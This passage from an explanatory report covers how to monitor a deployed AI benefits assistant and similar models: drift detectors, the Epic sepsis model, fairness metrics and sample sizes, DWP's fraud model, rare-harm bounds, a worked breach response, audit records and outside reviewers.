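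Dolin and colleagues suggest testing first for a change in the data, and then for a fall in performance. This order requires fewer labels when the first test needs only the inputs. It suits the predictive models they discuss, whose versions a hospital can often keep fixed, but they say their framework does not yet cover language models. Waiting for a change in the questions before checking the benefits assistant's answers would be a mistake, because the provider could change the model while the questions stay the same.

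Another approach is to test directly for harm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a method that raises an alarm only when a chosen measure of loss gets worse, regardless of how the inputs have changed. This avoids alarms about harmless changes but requires labels or a good substitute for them.

### How reliable drift detectors are

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five common detectors on a public dataset about people's incomes. Each simulated day's records came from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm in the 30-day test was false. The population stability index (PSI), which is popular in credit scoring, sorts records into bins and measures how much the share in each bin has changed. With 50 records a day and the usual threshold of 0.2, it gave a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records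 a day, it gave false alarms on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 it gave none.

Small samples are part of the explanation. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 (9 ÷ 50), which is close to the usual threshold. The dataset had 14 features, any of which could exceed it. A city that applied this threshold to a small daily sample could get an alarm almost every day.

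The other detectors gave few false alarms, but one of them, maximum mean discrepancy, almost never detected the changes that Singh introduced later. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions at the point where they differ most, had the best balance between avoiding false alarms and detecting real changes. It detected the largest change on up to 90% of days.

Some of Singh's results should be read with caution. The paper concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its detailed results are identical with and without the correction. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also produced fewer than one false alarm in 30 days, when fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should produce one on about half of all days. The software probably applied a stricter rule than the paper describes. The finding about PSI is more convincing because the effect is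 large and has a clear explanation.

Iovine and colleagues compared ten detectors that monitor a model's errors instead of its inputs, including CUSUM, on 16 datasets with known changes. The detectors generally did worse when the change was gradual, and their ranking depended on the model being monitored. On one dataset with gradual changes, the detector DDM had the best overall score with one model and by far the worst with another. CUSUM scored best with two of the three models but missed 30% to 60% of the changes.

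All the detectors in that benchmark ran at their default settings, as they probably would in many organisations. The results are therefore more a reason to calibrate a detector than to reject CUSUM. The city can choose an alarm level that suits its own error rate and number of checks, as in the table above.

*What Changed* (2026) found a similar trade-off between false alarms and misses. DDM had a false-alarm rate of 65% and missed 5% of changes, while another detector, ADWIN, had a false-alarm rate of 18% but missed 60% of changes on one type of data. When these detectors caught a change, the kind of drift they implied was right only half the time. The paper's own method made no mistakes, but it was tested on a small set of artificial data streams, so its performance on a real system is still unproven.

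Before relying on any detector, the city could replay three months of old conversations through it, from a period in which officers found no decline, and count the false alarms. It could then replace some correct answers with wrong ones and measure how long the detector takes to raise an alarm.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at their own health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It issued alerts for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right, according to NEJM Journal Watch. It identified just 183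 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

The study's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and the model scored 0.63. The developer's fact sheet had indicated 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

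Chance cannot explain that gap, because the 95% interval ran only from 0.62 to 0.64, but the gap is not evidence of a decline either. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. He considered Epic's definition, based on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Without an earlier result under the stricter definition, the study could not show whether the model had become worse at Michigan or had never worked well there.

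The start of the COVID-19 pandemic produced a different signal, a rise in sepsis alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the number of alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

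The mix of patients had clearly changed, since hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the model had become less accurate. Pausing the alerts may still have been sensible, because even correct alerts took up nurses' time during an emergency.

In later tests of the original model, AUCs ranged across hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes another Michigan study, in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. Some of the model's apparent predictive ability may therefore have come from signs that doctors already suspected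 sepsis.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently in the background. Because both versions scored patients at the same hospitals under the same definition of sepsis, this is much better evidence of a real difference than the 2021 comparison with Epic's fact sheet.

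The new version still produces many false alarms. When each health system set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 across the systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

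### How often to measure

How often to measure is an open question in the NIST report by Rao and colleagues. Workshop participants asked whether to measure on a schedule or in response to particular events. For the benefits assistant, it makes sense to do both.

Measuring more often does not help much if the total number of checks stays the same. If officers split their 753 monthly checks into weekly samples of about 174, each week's margin of error would be about 2.1 points, and nearly every verdict would be undetermined. It is better to spread the checks evenly over the month, add each result to the CUSUM chart the same day, and give a formal verdict once a month. With the same 63 hours of work, the chart then provides an early warning and the full month's sample provides a reliable figure.

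Some events justify extra checks immediately, such as a new language model, a change to the provider's instructions, a new benefit rule or a sudden shift in the questions. A small sample is enough for these checks because large failures are easy to find. If a new rule made 10% of housing answers wrong, checking 50 housing answers would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error. Officers should leave the extra answers out of the monthly rate unless they weight them correctly.

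The city can decide whether 753 checks a month are enough by comparing the cost of checking with the cost of a late alarm. A rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% would cause about 800 extra wrong answers a month. With 753 checks, about 400 of those would occur before the chart raised an alarm. Doubling the checks would halve the delay and prevent about 200 wrong answers. At the earlier estimate of $150 each, that would save about $30,000 every time the error rate doubled. The extra checks would take about 750 hours a year, which would also cost about $30,000 if an officer's time cost $40 an hour. More checking would pay for itself if such a decline happened at least once a year. A city whose provider replaces the model every few months might reasonably expect a decline that often, while one with a stable system could keep to 753 checks.

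## Measuring differences between groups and rare serious harms

The benefits assistant could meet its 2% limit every month and still fail a small group of residents badly. Suppose 4% of the 40,000 eligibility conversations are in Spanish, and the assistant gives a materially wrong answer in 12% of those and 1% of the others. The overall error rate is 1.44%, which is within the limit, but 192 Spanish conversations a month contain a wrong answer. The average can also hide rare, serious errors. If the assistant told residents to ignore an eviction notice in one conversation in 10,000, it would do so about four times a month and add only 0.01 percentage points to the error rate.

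NIST suggests looking beyond averages for clusters of failures that could be harmful, and breaking results down by characteristics such as race, age, gender, ability and region. This is hard because a sample large enough to measure the average contains few people from a small group and usually no examples of rare serious harms.

### Fairness metrics and why they conflict

The table applies the main fairness metrics to residents who ask the assistant whether they qualify for a benefit.

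| Metric | What the city would compare between groups |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all residents whom the assistant tells they qualify |
| False-negative rate | Share of eligible residents whom it tells they don't qualify |
| False-positive rate | Share of ineligible residents whom it tells they qualify |
| Calibration | Share who really qualify, among residents to whom it gave the same chance of qualifying |

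Researchers call equal selection rates "demographic parity". According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, medical researchers more often use equal opportunity, which requires every group to have the same sensitivity and therefore the same false-negative rate. Equalised odds also requires the same specificity, and therefore the same false-positive rate. Real rates never match exactly, so the monitoring tool in *FairMon* (2026) checks whether they stay within a set distance of each other.

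These metrics generally cannot all be equal when the groups have different base rates, meaning that different shares of them qualify. Suppose half of the older residents who ask about a heating grant qualify, but only a fifth of the younger ones do. Suppose also that the assistant's false-negative and false-positive rates are both 10% in each group.

| | Older residents | Younger residents |
|---|---|---|
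| Asked about the grant | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualify | 500 | 200 |
| Qualify, and the assistant said yes | 450 | 180 |
| Don't qualify, but the assistant said yes | 50 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 26% |
| Share of yes answers that were right | 90% | 69% |

The last row is a simple version of calibration for a system that answers only yes or no. With base rate b, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, it is

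share of yes answers that are right = b × s ÷ [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

Even if s and f are the same in both groups, the result still depends on b. For a yes to be equally reliable for younger residents, the assistant could wrongly say yes to only 20 of them instead of 80. Their false-positive rate would then be 2.5%, compared with 10% for the other group. To select 50% of each group, the assistant would have to say yes to 500 younger residents, at least 300 of whom don't qualify.

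The conflict is less severe for the benefits assistant than for a system that predicts crime or illness, because written rules determine who qualifies and a better assistant could bring its errors close to zero. If both error rates were 2%, a "yes" would be correct 98% of the time for older residents and 92% of the time for younger ones. If there were no errors, only the selection rates would differ, and nobody should equalise those by giving wrong answers.

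*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls choosing a metric a policy decision, because the trade-offs depend on what is at stake. The false-negative rate is probably the city's best choice, because an eligible resident who hears that she doesn't qualify may lose money and never find out. The selection rate is also practical because the city can calculate it without reference labels. A sudden change in one group's selection rate would be a good reason to check more of that group's answers. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that there are mathematical limits on how well anyone can estimate fairness without labels.

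### How many cases a small group needs

A random sample of 753 eligibility answers includes only about 30 from a group that makes up 4% of users. If the assistant's error rate in that group were 2%, officers would expect to find 0.6 errors. Finding none would not be reassuring, because it would happen 29% of the time even if the true rate were 4%, and it would rule out only rates above about 9.5%. Finding one would give an estimated error rate of 3.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 17%.

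To compare two groups properly, the city first has to choose the power of the test, which is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Telling 2% from 4% takes 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 cases in each group. At 30 a month, the city would need 38 months of ordinary samples.

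Officers can reach the required sample size faster by oversampling, checking extra conversations from the small group and giving them less weight in the overall rate. Over three months, the ordinary samples contain about 2,170 answers from everyone else. That is more than the 1,140 needed from each group when the two samples are the same size, so the small group needs only about 920. Officers would already have checked 90 of those, leaving 830, or about 23 extra hours of work a month.

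Pooling a year of ordinary samples gives 360 answers from the group without any extra sampling. If 7 were wrong, the interval would run from about 1% to 4%, which is narrow enough to rule out a very high error rate but not to confirm that the group's rate is within the limit. The provider may also have replaced the language model during the year, in which case the pooled figure would combine results from two systems.

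Neither approach works well for many groups at once. Ten small groups would need roughly ten times as many extra checks, and testing them all would produce more false alarms. Groups defined by a combination of characteristics are even harder to measure because they are smaller. Spanish speakers over 65, for example, might make up 0.4% of users, or three people in the monthly sample.

The city may also not know which group to examine. Dolin and colleagues describe a test that searches for the subgroup whose results have changed most, even when overall performance is stable. The user has to set a minimum subgroup size beforehand, so the test could miss a problem in a smaller group.

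Software for repeated fairness checks exists but is not yet standard. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that two free toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, measure a model's fairness only at a single point in time, while Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias metrics on a schedule. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM charts to gaps between groups of patients, but describes this as an initial probe, not a validated clinical tool.

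Even a small sample can reveal a large difference between groups. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition and recorded 10 false alerts, 8 of which involved Black people, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, but its significance depends on what share of the faces scanned were those of Black people. The 95% interval for 8 out of 10 runs from 44% to 97%, so the imbalance would be significant if that share was below 44%.

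The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* also reports that the National Physical Laboratory tested the system and found it balanced by ethnicity and gender at the settings officers use. In a designed test like this, testers can include as many people from each group as they need, but the conditions may differ from those on a busy street.

The city could run a cheaper test of the same kind by asking the assistant the same 500 questions in English and Spanish. Facchini's audit used this method on startup pitches. Since the questions match, a consistent gap must come from the language. But real Spanish speakers may ask about different benefits, so the test would not show how often they get wrong answers.

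### Fairness checks on a British fraud model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the benefit Universal Credit. The model refers high-risk requests to staff, who decide whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports how the model's results differed between groups from April 2024 to March 2025.

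DWP calculated how often the model referred each group's requests and how often staff then refused payment, counting each refusal as a correct referral. It divided each group's figures by those of a comparison group, usually the largest. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and DWP calls any ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 notable.

| Group | Comparison group | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of correct shares |
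|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as the comparison group, but those referrals were much less likely to be correct. DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for some ages. It urged caution about the oldest group, which made up 0.1% of the data and included only people with unusual claims, such as those who qualified through a partner. The small sample makes the ratio of 49 imprecise but is unlikely to explain the whole gap, which DWP found to be statistically significant.

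The figures for nationality show the conflict between fairness metrics in a real system. A referral was about equally likely to be correct for UK and non-UK nationals, so the model was fair by that metric. But it referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so they were also more than twice as likely to face an unnecessary check.

DWP treats two ratios that move in the same direction as a sign that the model is working, so it called the result for couples good. This rule seems too lenient. The model referred couples 83% as often as single people, but a couple's request was only about a fifth as likely to lead to a confirmed fraud (multiplying the two ratios, 0.83 × 0.24 ≈ 0.20).

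The analysis has some good safeguards. Staff do not see the model's risk rating, and they receive a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, so they cannot assume that every case is suspicious. That sample could also show whether the model misses more fraud in some groups than in others, but the published ratios cover only referrals.

DWP concluded that there were minimal concerns of discrimination, partly because the median delay was one day for referred requests that staff approved. A median can hide much longer waits for some people. The campaign group Big Brother Watch interpreted DWP's internal fairness analyses very differently, calling the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. The IMA, a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, considered possible discrimination by nationality and took no further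 action (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

DWP planned to retrain the model to reduce the gaps and then measure them again, which is essential because updating a model can also widen them. *Emerging algorithmic bias* used records of 1.74 million cases over 11 years from US veterans' hospitals to test models that predict complications after surgery. The gaps between groups changed over time, and updating the models closed them in some periods and widened them in others. These were research models tested on past records, but the updates were designed to sustain performance for the whole population, as many routine updates are.

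### When nobody recorded the group

DWP could analyse age because it had claimants' dates of birth, but it could not analyse any other legally protected characteristic. For others, such as ethnicity, it relied on optional questions, and it analyses the answers only if at least 70% of claimants respond. Too few of the people the model had referred had answered.

A threshold like this makes sense because people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer. Suppose 600 of a group's 1,000 members state their ethnicity, and the assistant's error rate among them is 2%. If the rate is 5% among the other 400, the group's true rate is 3.2%, but evaluators could not learn this from the available data.

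The city could use software that guesses ethnicity from surnames, but wrong guesses would make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose the software recognises 80% of a group that makes up 4% of users, and wrongly adds 3% of everyone else. Of 40,000 users, it would put 2,432 in the group, and only 1,280 of them would belong there. If the deployed AI system's true error rates were 6% for the group and 2% for everyone else, the measured rates would be about 4.1% and 2.0%, so the gap would look about half its true size. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many cases.

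If the city knew how accurate the software was, it could correct the measured gap, much as it can correct a model judge's scores. But the correction assumes that the software's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. That may be false if, for example, residents with the most recognisable names are also the most likely to write in another language.

Guessing may not avoid legal problems either, since a guess about somebody's ethnicity is probably sensitive data too. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion and health but not age or sex. Article 4a, which the European Union added to the AI Act in July 2026, allows some use of these data to detect and correct bias. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers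 of other AI, so the city could rely on it even if its assistant were not high-risk. The preamble mentions eligibility tools for public permits and licences as systems whose biases could keep people from public services.

The use must be strictly necessary, and the organisation has to meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose.
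- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

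The city should therefore try tests with invented residents before it collects anyone's ethnicity. It also could not send residents' ethnicity to its provider, but it could calculate the error rates itself and share the totals. A later reviewer might have to rely on those totals because of the deletion rule.

As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, Article 4a permits bias checks but does not require organisations like the city to do them. The article also does not require residents to answer questions about themselves.

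### What a clean record rules out

Suppose officers check 3,000 conversations and find no dangerous advice. If the true rate of dangerous advice is p, the chance that n conversations are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean conversations, the city can rule out rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.1% would still mean dangerous advice in about 40 of the month's 40,000 eligibility conversations.

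Ruling out a rate of one dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations takes about 30,000 conversations with no dangerous answers, or 2,500 hours of checking. At 753 conversations a month, checking them would take 40 months. A single dangerous answer would raise the requirement to about 47,000 conversations. The officers also have to recognise dangerous answers. If they missed a fifth of them, 3,000 apparently clean conversations would rule out only rates above 0.125%.

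Rare harms are easier to measure when they can occur only in a recognisable kind of conversation. If 50 residents a month mention that they are in danger, officers can check all 50 conversations. If they find no failures in a month, the failure rate in such conversations could still be nearly 6%, but a full year without failures would bring the upper bound down to 0.5%. This works only if the program that picks out these conversations rarely misses one.

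### Searches, attacks and incident reports

For most rare harms, the city will learn more by looking where they are likely to be. A model judge could read all 100,000 of the month's conversations and flag 400, of which officers might confirm 12 as dangerous. The city would then have 12 cases to investigate and a minimum count, but it wouldn't know how many the judge missed. Even if officers checked 3,000 of the unflagged conversations and found nothing, there could still be up to about 100 more dangerous ones, by the rule of three.

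DWP has the same difficulty with fraud. Over three years, its model identified around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff later rejected, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. DWP told members of Parliament in a letter that it could not give the exact share of requests that were fraudulent because it had no formal programme of random enquiries. It inferred the amount of fraud from wider statistics, and its estimate for 2024 to 2025 ranged from nothing to £60 million.

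Adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the system fail, can reveal a danger before it affects any resident. Suppose the assistant overlooks a threat of self-harm in 30% of test conversations where the threat comes in the middle of a long message about rent. That rate applies only to messages the testers wrote, so the city also needs the logs to estimate how many failures to expect in real use. If residents send about 20 such messages a month, the city can expect about six failures a month, provided that the real messages resemble the invented ones.

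Incident reports are often the only way to learn about harms that nobody thought to look for. They also contain details that a sample of conversations cannot, such as what happened to the resident afterwards. One confirmed report of dangerous advice disproves a claim that the assistant never gives it. But incident reports, like complaints about wrong answers, don't show how often harm occurs. A rise from six reports to twelve could simply reflect the city making its report button easier to find.

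Two incomplete lists of dangerous answers can sometimes be used to estimate the total number. Suppose residents report 20 dangerous answers over a year, a targeted search finds 30, and 6 are on both lists. The search found 6 of the 20 reported cases, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding unreported cases, its 30 cases are about 30% of the total, which is therefore around 100. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if the same obvious failures tend to appear on both lists, which seems likely here. It is also imprecise because only six cases overlap.

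Sharing reports would help small organisations most. If a harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a town with 2,000 eligibility conversations a month would see it about once every five months, and might treat each case as a one-off. Twenty such towns using the same assistant would see four cases a month between them. Rao and colleagues list a lack of information sharing about incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring, and report that practitioners have repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents. Until towns share reports, their common provider is best placed to notice the pattern, so each contract should require it to tell every customer about serious failures that any of them reports.

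## Acting on results and giving a reviewer evidence

Suppose the total on the city's CUSUM chart passes its alarm level of 4 on Tuesday 22 June 2027. Since 8 June, officers have found 17 materially wrong answers among 377, or 4.5%. Thirteen of the 17 are about housing support, the subject of only a tenth of eligibility conversations. The monitoring program alerts the head of the benefits office, who has two working days to act.

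### One breach from alert to closure

The head of the benefits office can act without proof. About 133 residents a day ask the assistant about housing support, and about a third of the housing answers that officers checked were wrong. If that share is typical, residents are getting about 45 wrong housing answers a day, which cost almost $7,000 at the earlier estimate of $150 each. Sending all 133 residents to officers instead would cost about $530 a day, at $4 each. Restricting the assistant is worthwhile if there is more than about an 8% chance that the alarm is real, so she switches off its housing answers that afternoon.

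On Wednesday, officers check whether the alarm is real. One of them rescores the 17 wrong answers, mixed with 17 accepted ones, without seeing the first scores. She disputes one, and a third officer agrees with the original score. The officers then check a new random sample of 400 answers from 8 to 22 June. They can't rely on the first 377 answers, which tend to exaggerate the problem because the chart raises an alarm when errors happen to bunch together. In the new sample, 16 answers (4%) are wrong, with a 95% interval from 2.5% to 6.4%. The whole interval is above the 2% limit, so the breach is confirmed.

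According to the records, the model version and the provider's instructions were the same before and after 8 June, but in 12 of the 13 wrong housing answers the assistant had looked up a passage from an old set of rules. The provider discovers that its staff rebuilt the search index on 8 June and included the council's archive by mistake. The staff hadn't told the city because they considered the work routine maintenance. To test this explanation, an engineer puts the 13 questions to a copy of the assistant that uses the 7 June index, and it answers 12 correctly.

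The weekly fixed test had given only a faint warning. Its score fell from 98 to 95 out of 100 on 14 June, but only ten of its questions were about housing, and staff put the fall down to chance.

The city has four possible responses, and each requires somebody with the authority to carry it out.

| Response | When it makes sense | Drawback in this case | Who needs the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
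| Restrict use | The errors are in one recognisable kind of question | Officers get about 133 more questions a day | Head of the benefits office |
| Return to an earlier version | The earlier version worked and still exists | The old index lacks any rule change since 7 June | The provider's engineer on call, whom the contract obliges to act on the city's request |
| Fix the fault | Somebody has found the cause and tested the repair | A hurried repair could break something else | The provider makes the repair, and the head of the benefits office accepts it |
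| Shut down | The harm is severe, or errors are widespread and nobody knows why | Officers get more than 1,300 eligibility questions a day | The city's chief executive, or a deputy when the alarm comes at a weekend |

The city keeps housing answers off and has the provider restore the old index on Friday, while its engineers build a clean new one. Going back to an earlier version is not always possible, because the provider may no longer offer the old model, as happened with most of the models in Facchini's audit.

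Before the housing answers go back on, officers test the restored assistant on 200 real housing questions from the log. One answer is wrong, so the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.1% to 2.8%. This rules out an error rate of one in three but does not show that housing answers meet the 2% limit. The head of the benefits office switches housing answers on again on Monday 28 June. Officers restart the chart at zero and check 200 live housing answers over the next week. A rule the city wrote beforehand keeps the breach open until officers have also scored July's ordinary sample and found no sign that the error has returned.

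The repair does not help the roughly 600 residents who have already received a wrong housing answer. Officers search the log for housing conversations in which the assistant used the archive, find 700, and spend 58 hours working out which answers were wrong. They write to everyone who left contact details and post a notice on the council's website for the others.

### What goes into the evidence record

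The city needs to keep enough records for an outsider to recompute its figures and see how it acted on them. The table shows a sample entry for June.

| Field | Entry for June 2027 |
|---|---|
| Metric | Error rate, version 3. The limit is 2%, judged with a 95% Wilson interval |
| Changes to the metric | None in June. Version 3, from January, added missed deadlines. Under version 2, June would have had 18 errors instead of 20 |
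| Sampling rule | A random draw each day, in proportion to that day's traffic. Seed and full list of conversation numbers stored |
| Data | 753 conversations with scores and with codes for names. Reviewers may read them at the benefits office |
| Completeness | Residents started 100,212 conversations, and the log holds 99,900. An outage on 17 June lost 312 |
| Versions | Exact model version, instructions version 14, scoring program 2.1. Search index of 8 June, replaced by that of 7 June on 25 June |
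| Monthly result | 20 wrong of 753, or 2.7% (interval 1.7% to 4.1%). Undetermined |
| Extra sample, 8 to 22 June | 16 wrong of 400, or 4.0% (interval 2.5% to 6.4%). Breach confirmed |
| Agreement | Two officers scored the same 100 answers and disagreed on one |
| Missed measurements | Nobody ran the fixed test on 21 June, because its account had expired |
| Decisions | 22 June: head of the benefits office switched off housing answers. 25 June: provider restored the old index. 28 June: housing answers back on. Breach still open |

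The assistant gave twice the permitted share of wrong answers for two weeks, but the monthly verdict is only "undetermined" because the month also includes better results from before and after the fault. Someone who saw only the monthly figure could miss the breach, so the city has to keep the extra sample too.

The lost conversations matter less. About 125 of the 312 would have been about eligibility, and even if every answer in them was wrong, they would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the month's error rate.

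To help a reviewer check that nobody edited the files later, the city can send the council's auditor a hash when the month closes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from the files. If anyone changes a score afterwards, the files will produce a different code. This can't show that the scores were recorded honestly in the first place, but it prevents the city from improving June's results unnoticed after seeing July's.

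### How a reviewer can test the record

The reviewer can start by running the city's sampling program with the stored seed and list. It should pick the same 753 conversations, and the stored scores should give 20 errors and the same interval. This check may take only an hour or two. It catches arithmetic mistakes and swapped samples but not wrong scores.

To test the scores, the reviewer needs an independent officer to rescore some answers, mainly from the 733 that the city accepted, because the city benefits from overlooking errors. If the new officer rescored 100 of these and found 2 wrong, the city's officers probably missed about 15 in all, and the month's error rate was closer to 4.6% than 2.7%. If the new officer found no errors in 100 answers, there could still be up to about 20 among the 733. Finding none in 300 would lower that limit to about 5. Rescoring 300 answers takes 25 hours.

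The reviewer should also trace an alert to its consequences. The alert of 22 June should match an entry in the assistant's own settings log, which shows when housing answers were switched off. The reviewer should then rebuild the CUSUM chart from the dated scores and check that there is an alert for every time it passed 4. If the chart passed 4 in February and there is no alert for February, either the alarm was broken or somebody ignored it.

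A reviewer should also ask about missed tests and changed definitions. The missed test on 21 June has an ordinary explanation, but a run of missed tests after each model update would not look like chance. If the city had narrowed its definition of an error just after a bad month, the reviewer could recompute the later months under the old definition.

### Who should carry out the review

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between internal reviewers, who may have conflicts of interest, and outside reviewers, who may not get the data they need. Public bodies are more independent than contractors but tend to conduct reviews less often.

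| Type of review | Who does it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | City staff from outside the benefits office | They can see all the records at once | They work for the organisation they are judging |
| Contracted | A firm the city pays | It can bring skills the city lacks | The city chooses the firm and the questions, and perhaps what to publish |
| Public | A regulator or state auditor | It can publish findings the city dislikes | Years may pass between visits |

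New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed how New York City's government oversees its AI and made recommendations in 2023. By April 2026, the city had only partly implemented them, according to City & State (2026). It had set up a steering committee and begun a process for assessing risks, but some of the assessments were voluntary, and the comptroller's office was concerned that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used. DiNapoli has also audited state agencies, and BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* reports that none of them had regularly audited their AI systems for accuracy, bias or reliability. Public review can expose such problems, but correcting them can take years.

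For the benefits assistant, a colleague from another department could recompute the figures every month, and an outside reviewer could rescore a sample once a year. A public auditor could later compare the two sets of results.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on publication to regulate automated hiring and promotion tools. Employers that use these tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers who break the law face civil penalties. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. But the law sets no limit on the differences in selection rates, so an employer can publish a large gap and keep using the tool.

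Few employers published anything in the early months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some had no such tool and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Employers make that decision themselves and need not publish it, so outsiders can't tell how many should have posted an audit and can't calculate a compliance rate.

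The comptroller then examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In an audit published in December 2025, he called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a summary of the findings reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

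The auditors also repeated some of the agency's work. The agency had found one case of non-compliance across 32 companies, while the auditors found 17 potential cases that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had caught 1 in 18 cases if all 17 were real, and still only 1 in 7 if just six were. Repeating the checks like this is far more informative than relying on the agency's own count, which could have been taken as evidence that nearly every company was complying.

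The agency has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. It could also ask employers who think they are exempt to briefly explain why in writing, so that a missing audit is no longer ambiguous. In the invented city, someone outside the benefits office should similarly keep the list of AI systems in use, including those that nobody measures.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside reviewers have recently begun to work inside AI companies. They mostly study the risks of powerful models rather than error rates in everyday use, but much of the evidence is confidential, as it is for the city's reviewer.

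Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which publishes its own results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. According to the terms quoted in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

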